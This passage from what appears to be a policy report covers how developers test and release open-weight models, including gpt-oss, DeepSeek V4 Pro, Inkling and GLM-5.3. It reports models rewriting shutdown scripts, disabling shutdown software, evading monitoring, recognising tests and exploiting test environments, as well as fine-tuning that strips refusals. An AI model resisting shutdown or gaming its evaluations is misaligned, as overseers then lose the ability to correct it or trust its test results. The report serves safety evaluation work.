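Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI, which had postponed the release for more safety checks, also tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

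Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. In Zhang's scheme, this attacker would be in the fourth of five tiers for both technical skill and money. They do not specify the size of the attacking group or how long it would persist.

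The researchers first produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and kept all of them private. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far from the High level and they doubted that a little more training would bring it there.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what someone could get from it with successful jailbreaks. The main biology results were:

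| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Retrained gpt-oss and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | gpt-oss one point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | gpt-oss lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | gpt-oss lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
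| Diagnosing failures in unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | gpt-oss lower | Clearly better than its competitors |

The released gpt-oss scored about zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the expert baseline. A developer that looked only at the released model's score would have concluded that it was harmless in the area where its refusals hid the most capability. However, even the retrained model scored below the experts at finding errors in procedures.

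SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, retrained gpt-oss scored about as high as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The other two open-weight models came out too late for this comparison.

Retraining made much less difference to the model's hacking ability. The team trained the model on 264 security puzzles, then tested it on a professional-level set held out of training. Its score on that set rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points.

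The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group searching public software for flaws on its own computers could make that many attempts, but a group attacking a live hospital network probably couldn't, because so many failures would attract attention.

Most of the model's failures in hacking came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. These weaknesses are not specific to security, so a later model that is better at long tasks of any kind could be much better at hacking without special training in it.

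OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not substantially advance the frontier. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

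The argument that gpt-oss was below the High level is that o3 was below High and retrained gpt-oss was generally no better. This holds only if OpenAI had classified o3 correctly and the tests covered the abilities that matter. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the open-weight models they compared it with, so the comparison overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, an error on the side of caution.

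The estimate of gpt-oss's worst case could still be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try to restore the biological knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI's training methods were probably better than those of most attackers in 2025, but attackers can adopt better methods later and apply them to the same weights. Because small advances can add up, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

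The design of OpenAI's gpt-oss test is now more useful than its results. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are now far better at hacking, so the finding is not evidence about a current model.

### What other developers have tested since

Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. Only OpenAI had reported testing a tampered model. Some of the others may have run such tests without publishing them, but users cannot know whether they did.

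Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company repeated the fine-tuning exercise on its Inkling models in 2026 and found that they gave no help with dangerous tasks beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Chinese developers have also begun to involve outsiders before release. Z.ai had security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. According to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026), Tencent worked with the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI to test its Hy4 model. It is unclear whether either company's testers retrained the model for harm, the part of OpenAI's study that matters most for open weights.

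### DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested after its release

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026, according to NVIDIA, which hosts the model. Concordia AI's assessment appeared about fifteen weeks later, too late to affect the decision to publish. It could still inform DeepSeek's next release and serve as a warning to people already using the model.

The evaluators compared V4 Pro 0813 with its April predecessor, with the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. They tested it in five domains, with and without additional guardrails.

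| Domain | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps people find and exploit weaknesses, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with failed experiments and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the strongest model tested |
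| Harmful manipulation | Worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, but more willing than other models to persuade people on harmful topics |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, but rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

In every domain, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the strongest open-weight models and the strongest closed ones. That would make it L1, the lowest tier in the policy DeepSeek published a week later. Its behaviour and the sharp drop in its safety scores under jailbreaks were more troubling. Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

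The shutdown result also has some support from elsewhere. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down. These findings give DeepSeek a reason to repeat the test before its next release, using scenarios the model is less likely to recognise as artificial.

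Because Concordia AI had only API access, its results do not show what the model could do if a team retrained it. The weights were already public, so someone could have tested this too, although retraining such a large model takes a lot of computing power.

In the gpt-oss study, most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a web browser, and specialised training for hacking added little. If V4 Pro behaves similarly, API tests with strong jailbreaks and good tools might reveal much of its worst-case capability. But the two models come from different companies and were released a year apart, so they may respond differently to retraining. A developer could find out by giving its outside evaluators the weights and enough computing power before release.

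### Passing is weaker evidence than failing

No number of reassuring test results can prove that a model is safe, though one convincing demonstration can prove that it is dangerous. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons this in February 2026, Zhang reports. Evaluators may have missed a better prompt, a useful tool or a harm that nobody thought to test for.

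Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model provides dangerous help in response to 1% of requests, evaluators who ask 300 times still have a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A 1% failure rate matters because people who have downloaded the model can ask as often as they like.

When a model passes a test, the evaluators should record how hard they tried to make it fail, including the attacker they assumed, the number of attempts and the money they spent. One credible failure in a severe domain should stop the release until someone has explained it, even if the average score is good. Developers also need a rule for inconclusive results. Zhang notes that, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer of a hosted model can respond to such doubt with more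 monitoring, but an open-weight developer should treat an inconclusive result as a fail.

This rule could keep some harmless models private, particularly if evaluators are nervous about ruling out risks. The rule is more practical if the developer decides beforehand what evidence would be enough to rule out a risk, such as a failed attempt by an expert team with an agreed budget.

### Models that recognise a test

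The signs of test recognition that Concordia AI found in its shutdown tests make the average result hard to use as a pass mark. For example, suppose a developer runs 200 shutdown scenarios and allows interference in no more than 30%. These figures are invented:

| What the model's written reasoning shows | Scenarios | Interfered with shutdown | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It mentions a possible test | 120 | 12 | 10% |
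| It does not mention a test | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| All scenarios | 200 | 48 | 24% |

The model passes on average but fails badly in the scenarios it apparently treated as real. A developer should apply the limit separately to these scenarios and to the rest, and act on the worse result. This method is imperfect because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the two groups of scenarios may differ in other ways.

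Some models also bypass the task. Concordia AI observed that V4 Pro sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Such shortcuts can make a model look better at biology than it is, though the ability to find them may itself be a sign of hacking risk. Evaluators therefore need to read the logs before accepting a pass or a fail.

### Questions that leak into training data

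Developers train models on large collections of text from the internet, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. If the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge leak this way, the model may seem more capable than it is, and the developer may be too cautious. But if the prompts of a refusal test leak, the model may learn to refuse those particular prompts and look safer than it is.

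Leakage can also distort comparisons between models. If a rival open-weight model was trained on the test questions and the candidate was not, the rival's score will be too high and the candidate will appear to add less risk than it does. Under a policy like DeepSeek's, this could move the candidate down a tier.

On some benchmarks that were not in DeepSeek's own report, including one for hacking, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse than the company's results suggested. Questions from the reported benchmarks may have leaked into the model's training data, or DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests on which its model did well. Either way, the public benchmarks a developer chooses are a poor basis for a release decision.

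Developers can use public questions during training to find faults, but they should base the pass mark on test material the model has never seen, such as the laboratory procedures that OpenAI's biologists wrote out. Evaluators can also run both a public test and a new version of it, and investigate if the scores differ by more than chance would explain. Fully open developers have an advantage because outsiders can search their training data for the test questions.

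### Safeguards that look durable

Developers sometimes train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning and then want credit for this in their safety assessment, but Casper and colleagues advise caution. Researchers who design such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other teams attacked them, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. A step can use more than one example, so the figures are not directly comparable, but independent attackers have repeatedly broken defences that their designers thought were strong.

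Even a defence that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat. Casper and colleagues add that most studies test only fine-tuning, although people can also weaken a model's safeguards by modifying it in other ways, and a defence that works well against one method may fail against another.

For severe harms, developers should set the pass mark as if the model's refusals had been removed. A developer could make an exception if an independent team, with the assumed attacker's budget and a free choice of methods, had tried and failed to defeat the safeguard. The developer should report the result as the money, time and skill the attack took, because "resisted 5,000 steps" means little to the people who approve a release.

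### Who should own the benchmark

A developer that writes the questions, runs the test and sets the pass mark can make the test a little easier to pass at each step without noticing. It should stay responsible for the pass mark, since it has to answer for the release. But someone else should control the questions that decide whether the model passes, keep them out of training data and replace them when they leak.

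Specialists are often the best people to write these questions. A company's general safety team might not know which details would help a terrorist, and so might mark a dangerous answer as harmless. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, has built a benchmark for its own field. In the pilot, almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help in preparing terrorist activity despite the guardrails, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

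Government institutes can test models from different companies on the same basis. AISI does this with its own simulated networks and its own hacking tasks, which have four levels of difficulty. If each developer built its own networks, a model might score higher only because its network was easier to hack.

An outside organization's tests are of limited use if it doesn't name the models in its results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in 2025 and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. But most of its reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The developers may learn something from them, but a hospital can't use anonymous results to choose between two models.

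Outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes. A second group of specialists could review them under a confidentiality agreement, and the owner could publish old questions once it had replaced them. Developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to a foreign government, particularly one that wants its own country's companies to beat them. An independent non-profit such as SecureBio could run the decisive test instead, for a fee agreed in advance and with the right to publish the score and name the model.

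## How developers decide on full release, staged release or none

A developer uses tests to estimate how much harm a model could do if misused, then decides who may use the model and in what form. Tse and colleagues think the relevant question is often which release channel is appropriate, not whether to release the model at all. DeepSeek takes the same view in its December 2026 policy, according to ChinaTechNews.

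### Six options

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Anyone, including people who retrain it | Only its future models |
| Publish a smaller or altered version | Anyone, but only in that version | Access to the original model |
| Host it only | Customers of the developer's service | The filters, the accounts and the model |
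| Start with vetted users | Testers and security teams chosen by the developer | Who has access, and whether to widen it |
| Wait | Nobody outside the company yet | Everything |
| Withhold | Nobody outside the company, with no release planned | Everything, provided nobody steals the weights |

A staged release uses several of these in turn, for example vetted users, then a hosted service, then public weights.

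A developer can choose among the options by starting with its harshest test, in which a skilled team retrains the model to cause harm. If the model still stays within the developer's limits, the developer can publish the weights. If it stays within them only when guardrails are on, the developer can host the model on its own servers. If guardrails are not enough, the developer should limit the model to a few vetted testers or keep it inside the company.

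Whether a model meets a developer's safety limit can depend on how it is released. In Concordia AI's shutdown test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 12% with guardrails and 40% without them. Under a hypothetical limit of 20%, DeepSeek could have hosted the model with guardrails but not published it, because its score without them was too high.

Publishing an altered version of a model is a compromise that is hard to do well. Developers can try "unlearning", further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have broken the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering the training data has a longer-lasting effect, but a developer that discovers the danger in a finished model would have to train it again. Thinking Machines is studying whether developers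 can reduce dangerous specialist knowledge without reducing general intelligence, and calls this an open research question. A smaller version is easier to produce, but more people can afford to run it.

Letting only approved users download a model's weights falls between hosting the model and publishing the weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that developers might one day limit some weights to verified users and approved purposes, much as institutions restrict access to medical databases. Hospitals and researchers could then run the model on their own machines. But every approved user would have a complete copy, and one careless or dishonest user could put it online for everyone.

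### DeepSeek's two approvals

Because DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, clearing a model for its hosted service does not clear the weights.

DeepSeek's rule of separate approvals matters most when a model has run as a service for months without trouble. The service's filters may have stopped the requests that would have caused harm, yet managers may take the record as evidence that the model itself is safe. The rule requires someone at the company to review the model's results without guardrails before the weights are published.

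DeepSeek does not release a model if evaluators find its residual risk unacceptable. It may pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous capabilities, as the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*. Pausing does not make the model less dangerous, though its tier may fall if competitors publish stronger models in the meantime. How reliably a capability can be removed depends on the method, so DeepSeek should treat the altered model as a new candidate and have evaluators try to restore the capability.

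DeepSeek can also sell access to a model that it considers too dangerous to publish. ChinaTechNews points out that people outside China might then have to use the hosted service or rely on older or less risky downloads. A foreign hospital that cannot send patient records to DeepSeek's servers would be limited to the downloads. DeepSeek would earn money from a model that nobody else could host. Since it has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses, outsiders could find it hard to tell whether it declined to publish a model for safety or commercial reasons.

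Keeping a model on the company's servers protects people only while the weights stay secret. According to 程, DeepSeek secures its models and infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Security mattered less when DeepSeek published most of its weights, but it will have to be much better if the company begins to withhold its most dangerous models.

### Inkling: no material added risk

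Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and audio, on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists research and fine-tuning among the reasons for opening the model's weights.

Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It considered a comparison of dangerous capabilities necessary but not sufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its customisability or its accessibility could make a harmful ability easier to use. These questions matter because a model might contain no more information about a dangerous procedure than other models do, but give a beginner much better help because it can process a photograph of the failed experiment.

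The company ran three sets of internal tests on Inkling. The first measured the model's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge. The second combined direct requests for harmful content with tasks in which the model used tools. In the third, testers paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, which also showed whether the model refused too much. These prompts covered 17 languages and included text, images and audio. In all three sets, Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

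Four outside organisations had early access:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Violations of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and recognition of tests |

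Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities. NVIDIA, which offers Inkling on its platform, adds that the tests included variants with their refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was "not likely to add material risk" compared with existing open-weight models.

This process is fairly thorough for a model behind the frontier, but the criterion is loose. The company did not quantify "material" when it stated the criterion, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same results meant the model had passed. A score in line with other open-weight models is also reassuring only if those models were safe enough to publish. The company set out this reasoning in an essay dated 31 July, sixteen days after the release, too late for criticism to affect the decision.

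Methods for estimating worst-case and marginal risk are still developing. Thinking Machines relied on estimates of both when it released Inkling, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites research on how to estimate them, including how far safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. The company deserves credit for admitting that its estimates are uncertain, and other developers who use such estimates to justify a release should allow for the uncertainty too.

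### GLM-5.3: two weeks of restricted access

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the delay to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This explains Z.ai's caution, but it is not quite a release criterion because it does not specify what result would make publication acceptable.

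Z.ai had good evidence that caution was necessary. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, but wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. The new model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on tests of exploiting flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already cited a consultant at GuidePoint Security who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2.

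Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its API, and finally published the weights under the MIT licence. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not independent of the company, but others could easily have corrected him if he were wrong.

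Dataconomy records that the company gave paying subscribers hosted access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June, before releasing its weights, so some of the delay to GLM-5.3 may have been ordinary business practice. The vetted partners and the public explanation were new.

Z.ai did not explain what would have made it wait longer. It announced the length of the delay before the evaluation had finished. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company published the weights only once safety evaluations and release preparations were "complete", which does not necessarily mean that the model passed the evaluations.

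The delay also offered limited protection, because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. All of GLM-5.3's improvements came from later training, so a well-funded group could have started its own security training on GLM-5.2 without waiting for the new model. The delay mainly affected the much larger number of people who could use a finished hacking model but not make one.

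### gpt-oss: a postponement for more tests

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for additional safety testing. Its researchers trained the model further to make it more capable of causing harm. They found that it still stayed below the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and added little to what existing models could already do. The company published the weights in August.

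By the time Özcan and colleagues wrote about the release, people had published hundreds of versions of the model with the refusals removed. These versions confirm that built-in safeguards are fragile, but they are weak evidence against OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI had assumed that people would remove the refusals and had tested such a version. They would have been stronger evidence against the decision if OpenAI had released the model on the grounds that it refused dangerous requests.

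Özcan and colleagues' stronger objection is that OpenAI decided by measuring its model against a moving target, using its own internal framework and without external oversight. Outside experts at SecureBio helped with the biology tests, but only OpenAI could decide whether the results were good enough. OpenAI's example evidently did not oblige competitors to do the same, since DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

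It is unclear what OpenAI would have done if the retrained model had reached High. Without safeguards that withstand hostile fine-tuning, it would probably have had to train a less dangerous version, host the model or cancel the release. A company that chooses among these options before testing is less likely to avoid all three when a launch is close, for example by reinterpreting the result.

### What defenders gain from a delay

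Thinking Machines argues for staged release because defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but anyone with access is a potential attacker. A developer can begin with monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning or a group of vetted defenders, and widen access as the evidence allows. The company adds that the stages have to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

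When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The two weeks before the weights came out left very little time for repairs. If all the vulnerabilities had still needed fixing, maintainers would have had to fix about 174 a day. Some were probably fixed already, and many may have been minor. But users also have to install each repair before attackers learn from it, as GLM-5.3 did in the Firefox experiment.

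The delay was also short compared with the time defenders already had. Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. By that estimate, defenders with access to the best closed models already had roughly 200 days to prepare, and Z.ai gave them another 14, or about 7% more.

Those 14 days could still help a bank's security team that had never had access to the closed models. Even a team that had that access would benefit from running the model that criminals would soon download, because it could look for the flaws that this model tends to find. The benefit depends on which teams the developer admits. The developer can easily vet large security companies, but a water company with one IT employee may never hear about the programme.

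Vetted access can be permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this permanent arrangement with Z.ai's temporary one. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI competes with Z.ai and has an interest in such warnings, but permanent registration can keep out some attackers indefinitely, whereas Z.ai could do so only until it published the weights.

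### What a hosted stage can reveal

A hosted stage also shows the developer which jailbreaks people try, which harmful requests get past the filters and whether the model behaves strangely in long tasks that no evaluator thought of. Ordinary customers find many faults because so many people use the model.

But monitoring a hosted model before releasing its weights misses some of the most important evidence. A criminal who expects the weights in two weeks has little reason to reveal a plan on a monitored service. The hosted model also has its guardrails on, and customers usually cannot retrain it. Hosted fine-tuning is more informative, because the developer can examine the training examples that customers supply and test the resulting models. These tests would show, for instance, how often harmless customisation weakens the model's refusals.

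A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much a stage might help. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a severe flaw that the developer's tests missed, and that a hosted stage would expose half of such flaws. If the stage passes without incident, the chance that the model has a severe flaw is:

(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1%

The stage has halved the risk. But if the flaw appears only after hostile fine-tuning, an ordinary hosted service might reveal almost none of these cases, and the risk would stay close to 2%. A month without problems would then make the developer more confident without making the release much safer.

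### Rivals, and the last step

If a competitor publishes a similar model while a cautious developer is still waiting, further delay protects fewer people, and the competitor gets the attention, users and outside contributions. How quickly DeepSeek and Alibaba followed gpt-oss shows that this worry is realistic.

The chance that a rival will publish first is a better argument against a long delay than a short one. Z.ai could sell hosted access to GLM-5.3 before publishing it, so waiting did not mean giving up all its revenue. If a rival had published an equally dangerous model on the fifth day, Z.ai could have reconsidered the remaining nine days of its delay. It could also have watched how people misused the rival's model, which is better evidence than any simulation and is not available to the developer that publishes first.

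Competition does more damage when each company expects its rivals to release their models anyway. Each may then shorten its tests, and all of them may release earlier than any of them wanted. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards for open release, partly because each developer currently relies on its own judgement. Even a modest agreement, such as a minimum period in which only vetted users can access any model that outperforms all earlier ones at hacking, would reduce the advantage of releasing first.

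Staged release has another limit, even with cooperation, because a developer can reverse every stage except the last, when it publishes the weights. It can close a vetted programme in an hour and withdraw a hosted model in a day, but it cannot recall published weights, whether it released them in stages or immediately. If a published model later proves to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures across the wider ecosystem.

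A staged release is worth having only if the developer is prepared to stop before full release. Stopping gets harder as the release approaches, because customers have built products on the hosted model, partners are expecting the weights and the company may have announced a date. In principle, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and it accepts that it might hold a model back until defences improve.

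### Evidence for moving to the next stage

The evidence a developer requires before each step of a staged release should match what changes at that step. Moving from vetted users to a hosted service exposes the guardrails to the public, so the developer needs to know that they work. Publishing the weights removes the guardrails, so the developer can no longer count their performance as evidence that release is safe.

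| Step | Evidence that would justify it | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| From the company to vetted users | Checks on each user, secure access and a way to cut it off | A signed promise not to misuse the model |
| From vetted users to a hosted service | Guardrails that withstand jailbreaks adapted to the model, at the budget of the attacker the developer has assumed | A high refusal rate on ordinary harmful prompts |
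| From a hosted service to public weights | An independent team retrains the model for harm and it stays within the limit; users have installed repairs for the most serious flaws it found | Several quiet weeks on the hosted service |

The last condition would be difficult to meet in full, because some organisations take years to install repairs. A developer could set a realistic threshold, such as repairs on 90% of the affected systems it can measure, and a date to review the decision if that threshold has not been met.

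None of the four developers appears to have published evidence requirements of this kind for each stage before a release. DeepSeek comes closest, having stated what it needs before it publishes weights at each tier, including tests without guardrails and, for the most capable models, a safety margin. But at L2 it has only promised to consider a staged release, and press accounts of the policy mention no test for moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI had defined its High level before it tested gpt-oss, which gave it a fixed criterion for publishing but not for any intermediate step. Thinking Machines has committed to following the evidence without specifying how much is enough, and it acknowledges that it has not worked out all the steps. Z.ai announced a number of days rather than an evidence requirement.

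A fixed delay has some merit, because defenders can plan around it and the company cannot quietly extend its commercial advantage. Z.ai could have kept the two weeks as a minimum and added the condition that it would publish the weights on 28 August only if an independent team had failed to get more than a stated level of hacking ability out of them. Otherwise, it would keep the model hosted. Customers would then have known from the start that the weights might not be released.

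## How the decision is documented

A condition for publishing weights, such as the hacking limit Z.ai could have set for GLM-5.3, constrains a developer only if somebody can check later whether the model met it. An internal release record makes this possible. It lists what the developer required, which version of the model it tested, what the result was and who approved publication. The public model card comes with the weights and explains to users what the model is for, where it fails and how it scored. Many developers add a longer technical report on how they built and tested the model, and some must also file reports by law.

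A release record can include material that should stay private, such as the prompts that produced the most dangerous answers. A hospital choosing a model doesn't need those prompts, but it needs to know whether the published test results are for the file it downloaded. A developer can write most of the model card from a good release record. A developer that keeps only a card may find a year later that nobody remembers why the team skipped a test.

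### Model cards since 2019

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. Every trained model would have a short document giving its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. One of their examples was for a program that detects smiles in photographs, with separate error rates by age and gender. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) still cites the paper as a standard for basic information about a model.

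Mitchell and colleagues designed their format for people deciding whether to use a model. It had no section for explaining why the developer had decided to release the model. This omission mattered little for a smile detector. A developer today can still fill in every section of the original format without mentioning a release threshold or an approving body.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also use cards to disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. Many recent models reason this way, and a model could plan something harmful in its reasoning while its final answer looks harmless. For downloaded weights, the developer can describe only the monitoring on its own service, and whoever runs the model elsewhere has to supply their own monitoring.

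### What DeepSeek has to write down

程 reports that, under its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model it releases, and a technical report where appropriate. These documents must identify the model, its version, its provider and its release date. They must also describe the model's design, size, licence, intended uses, known limitations and training data, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in that data.

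DeepSeek must also confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk domains it covered, summarise the results (including those of outside evaluators) and give its main conclusions and the reasons for the release. The reasons are the most useful part for outsiders. If DeepSeek explains that a model is L1 for hacking because Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger, anyone with enough computing power can check this by testing both models, whereas nobody can check a bare statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Press accounts of the policy mention no minimum level of detail.

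The phrase "where appropriate" also allows DeepSeek to publish less than before. In an undated disclosure about how it trains its models, DeepSeek stated that it publishes comprehensive technical reports for each model. Under the new wording, it could omit these reports for some models, including those that outsiders most want to understand.

Behind the card there is a risk estimate with five parts. The entries in this example are invented:

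| What DeepSeek records | Example for a model that is good at hacking |
|---|---|
| Severity | One attack could close a hospital's emergency department for a week |
| Likelihood | About 105 such attacks next year if the company publishes the weights |
| Uncertainty and its sources | Anywhere from 90 to 130, mainly because nobody knows how many criminals could run the model |
| Marginal contribution | 5 of the 105 attacks |
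| Cumulative contribution | 18 of the 105, counting the company's three earlier releases |

DeepSeek has to write this estimate down, but press accounts mention no duty to publish it. According to 程, the safety margin for an L3 model is explicitly an internal record. The card's required contents don't include the ethics committee's approval either, though DeepSeek could include it among its reasons. If the committee blocks a release, there is no card, so outsiders may never learn that the model existed.

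### What readers can learn about three recent releases

To check a release decision, a reader needs to know which criterion the developer applied, what the result was, who approved the release and when. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss covers the first two well, giving both the limit (the High level) and the retrained model's scores. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, but it is unclear which executive approved the release or when.

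Thinking Machines also gave a criterion for releasing Inkling, that the weights should add no material risk, and named its outside testers. Because the company set no numerical threshold for "material" risk, readers cannot tell how close Inkling came to failing. It is also unclear who at the company approved the release.

Ai2 publishes the data, code and checkpoints behind its Olmo models, so their users can check far more than users of gpt-oss or Inkling can. They can rerun a test, look for its questions in the training data and compare the finished model with earlier checkpoints. However, Ai2's account of what it shares doesn't mention any limit that a model had to stay within or who approved the model. A biologist could measure how much an Olmo model knows about pathogens but wouldn't know how much Ai2 would have considered too much.

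Even a fully open release can leave the decision to release the model undocumented. This omission matters less for a model well behind the frontier, but a release record would take Ai2 about a page per model, and the institute has less reason than a company to keep it private.

Peer review can improve documentation after a model is released. Tse and colleagues count it among the best practices for open releases. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed paper on the model appeared in *Nature* that September. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, credits the *Nature* paper with clarifying how DeepSeek had used other models to generate training data. Peer review that comes eight months after the weights are published cannot influence the release, but a developer that expects it may keep better records.

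### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency about their most important models as of May 2025. Five of the models had open weights. The average for all 13 companies was just under 41 points, down from 58 in 2024.

The fall was probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only 9 unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Also, seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for information about the rest. But some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of open-weight models, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

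On average, developers of open models were more transparent than developers of closed ones, but they differed enormously. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more influential, averaged 30. The three groups of indicators closest to a release decision show the same split:

| Developer and model | Risks and risk tests | Safeguards in the model | Release process |
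|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 60% | 60% | 88% |
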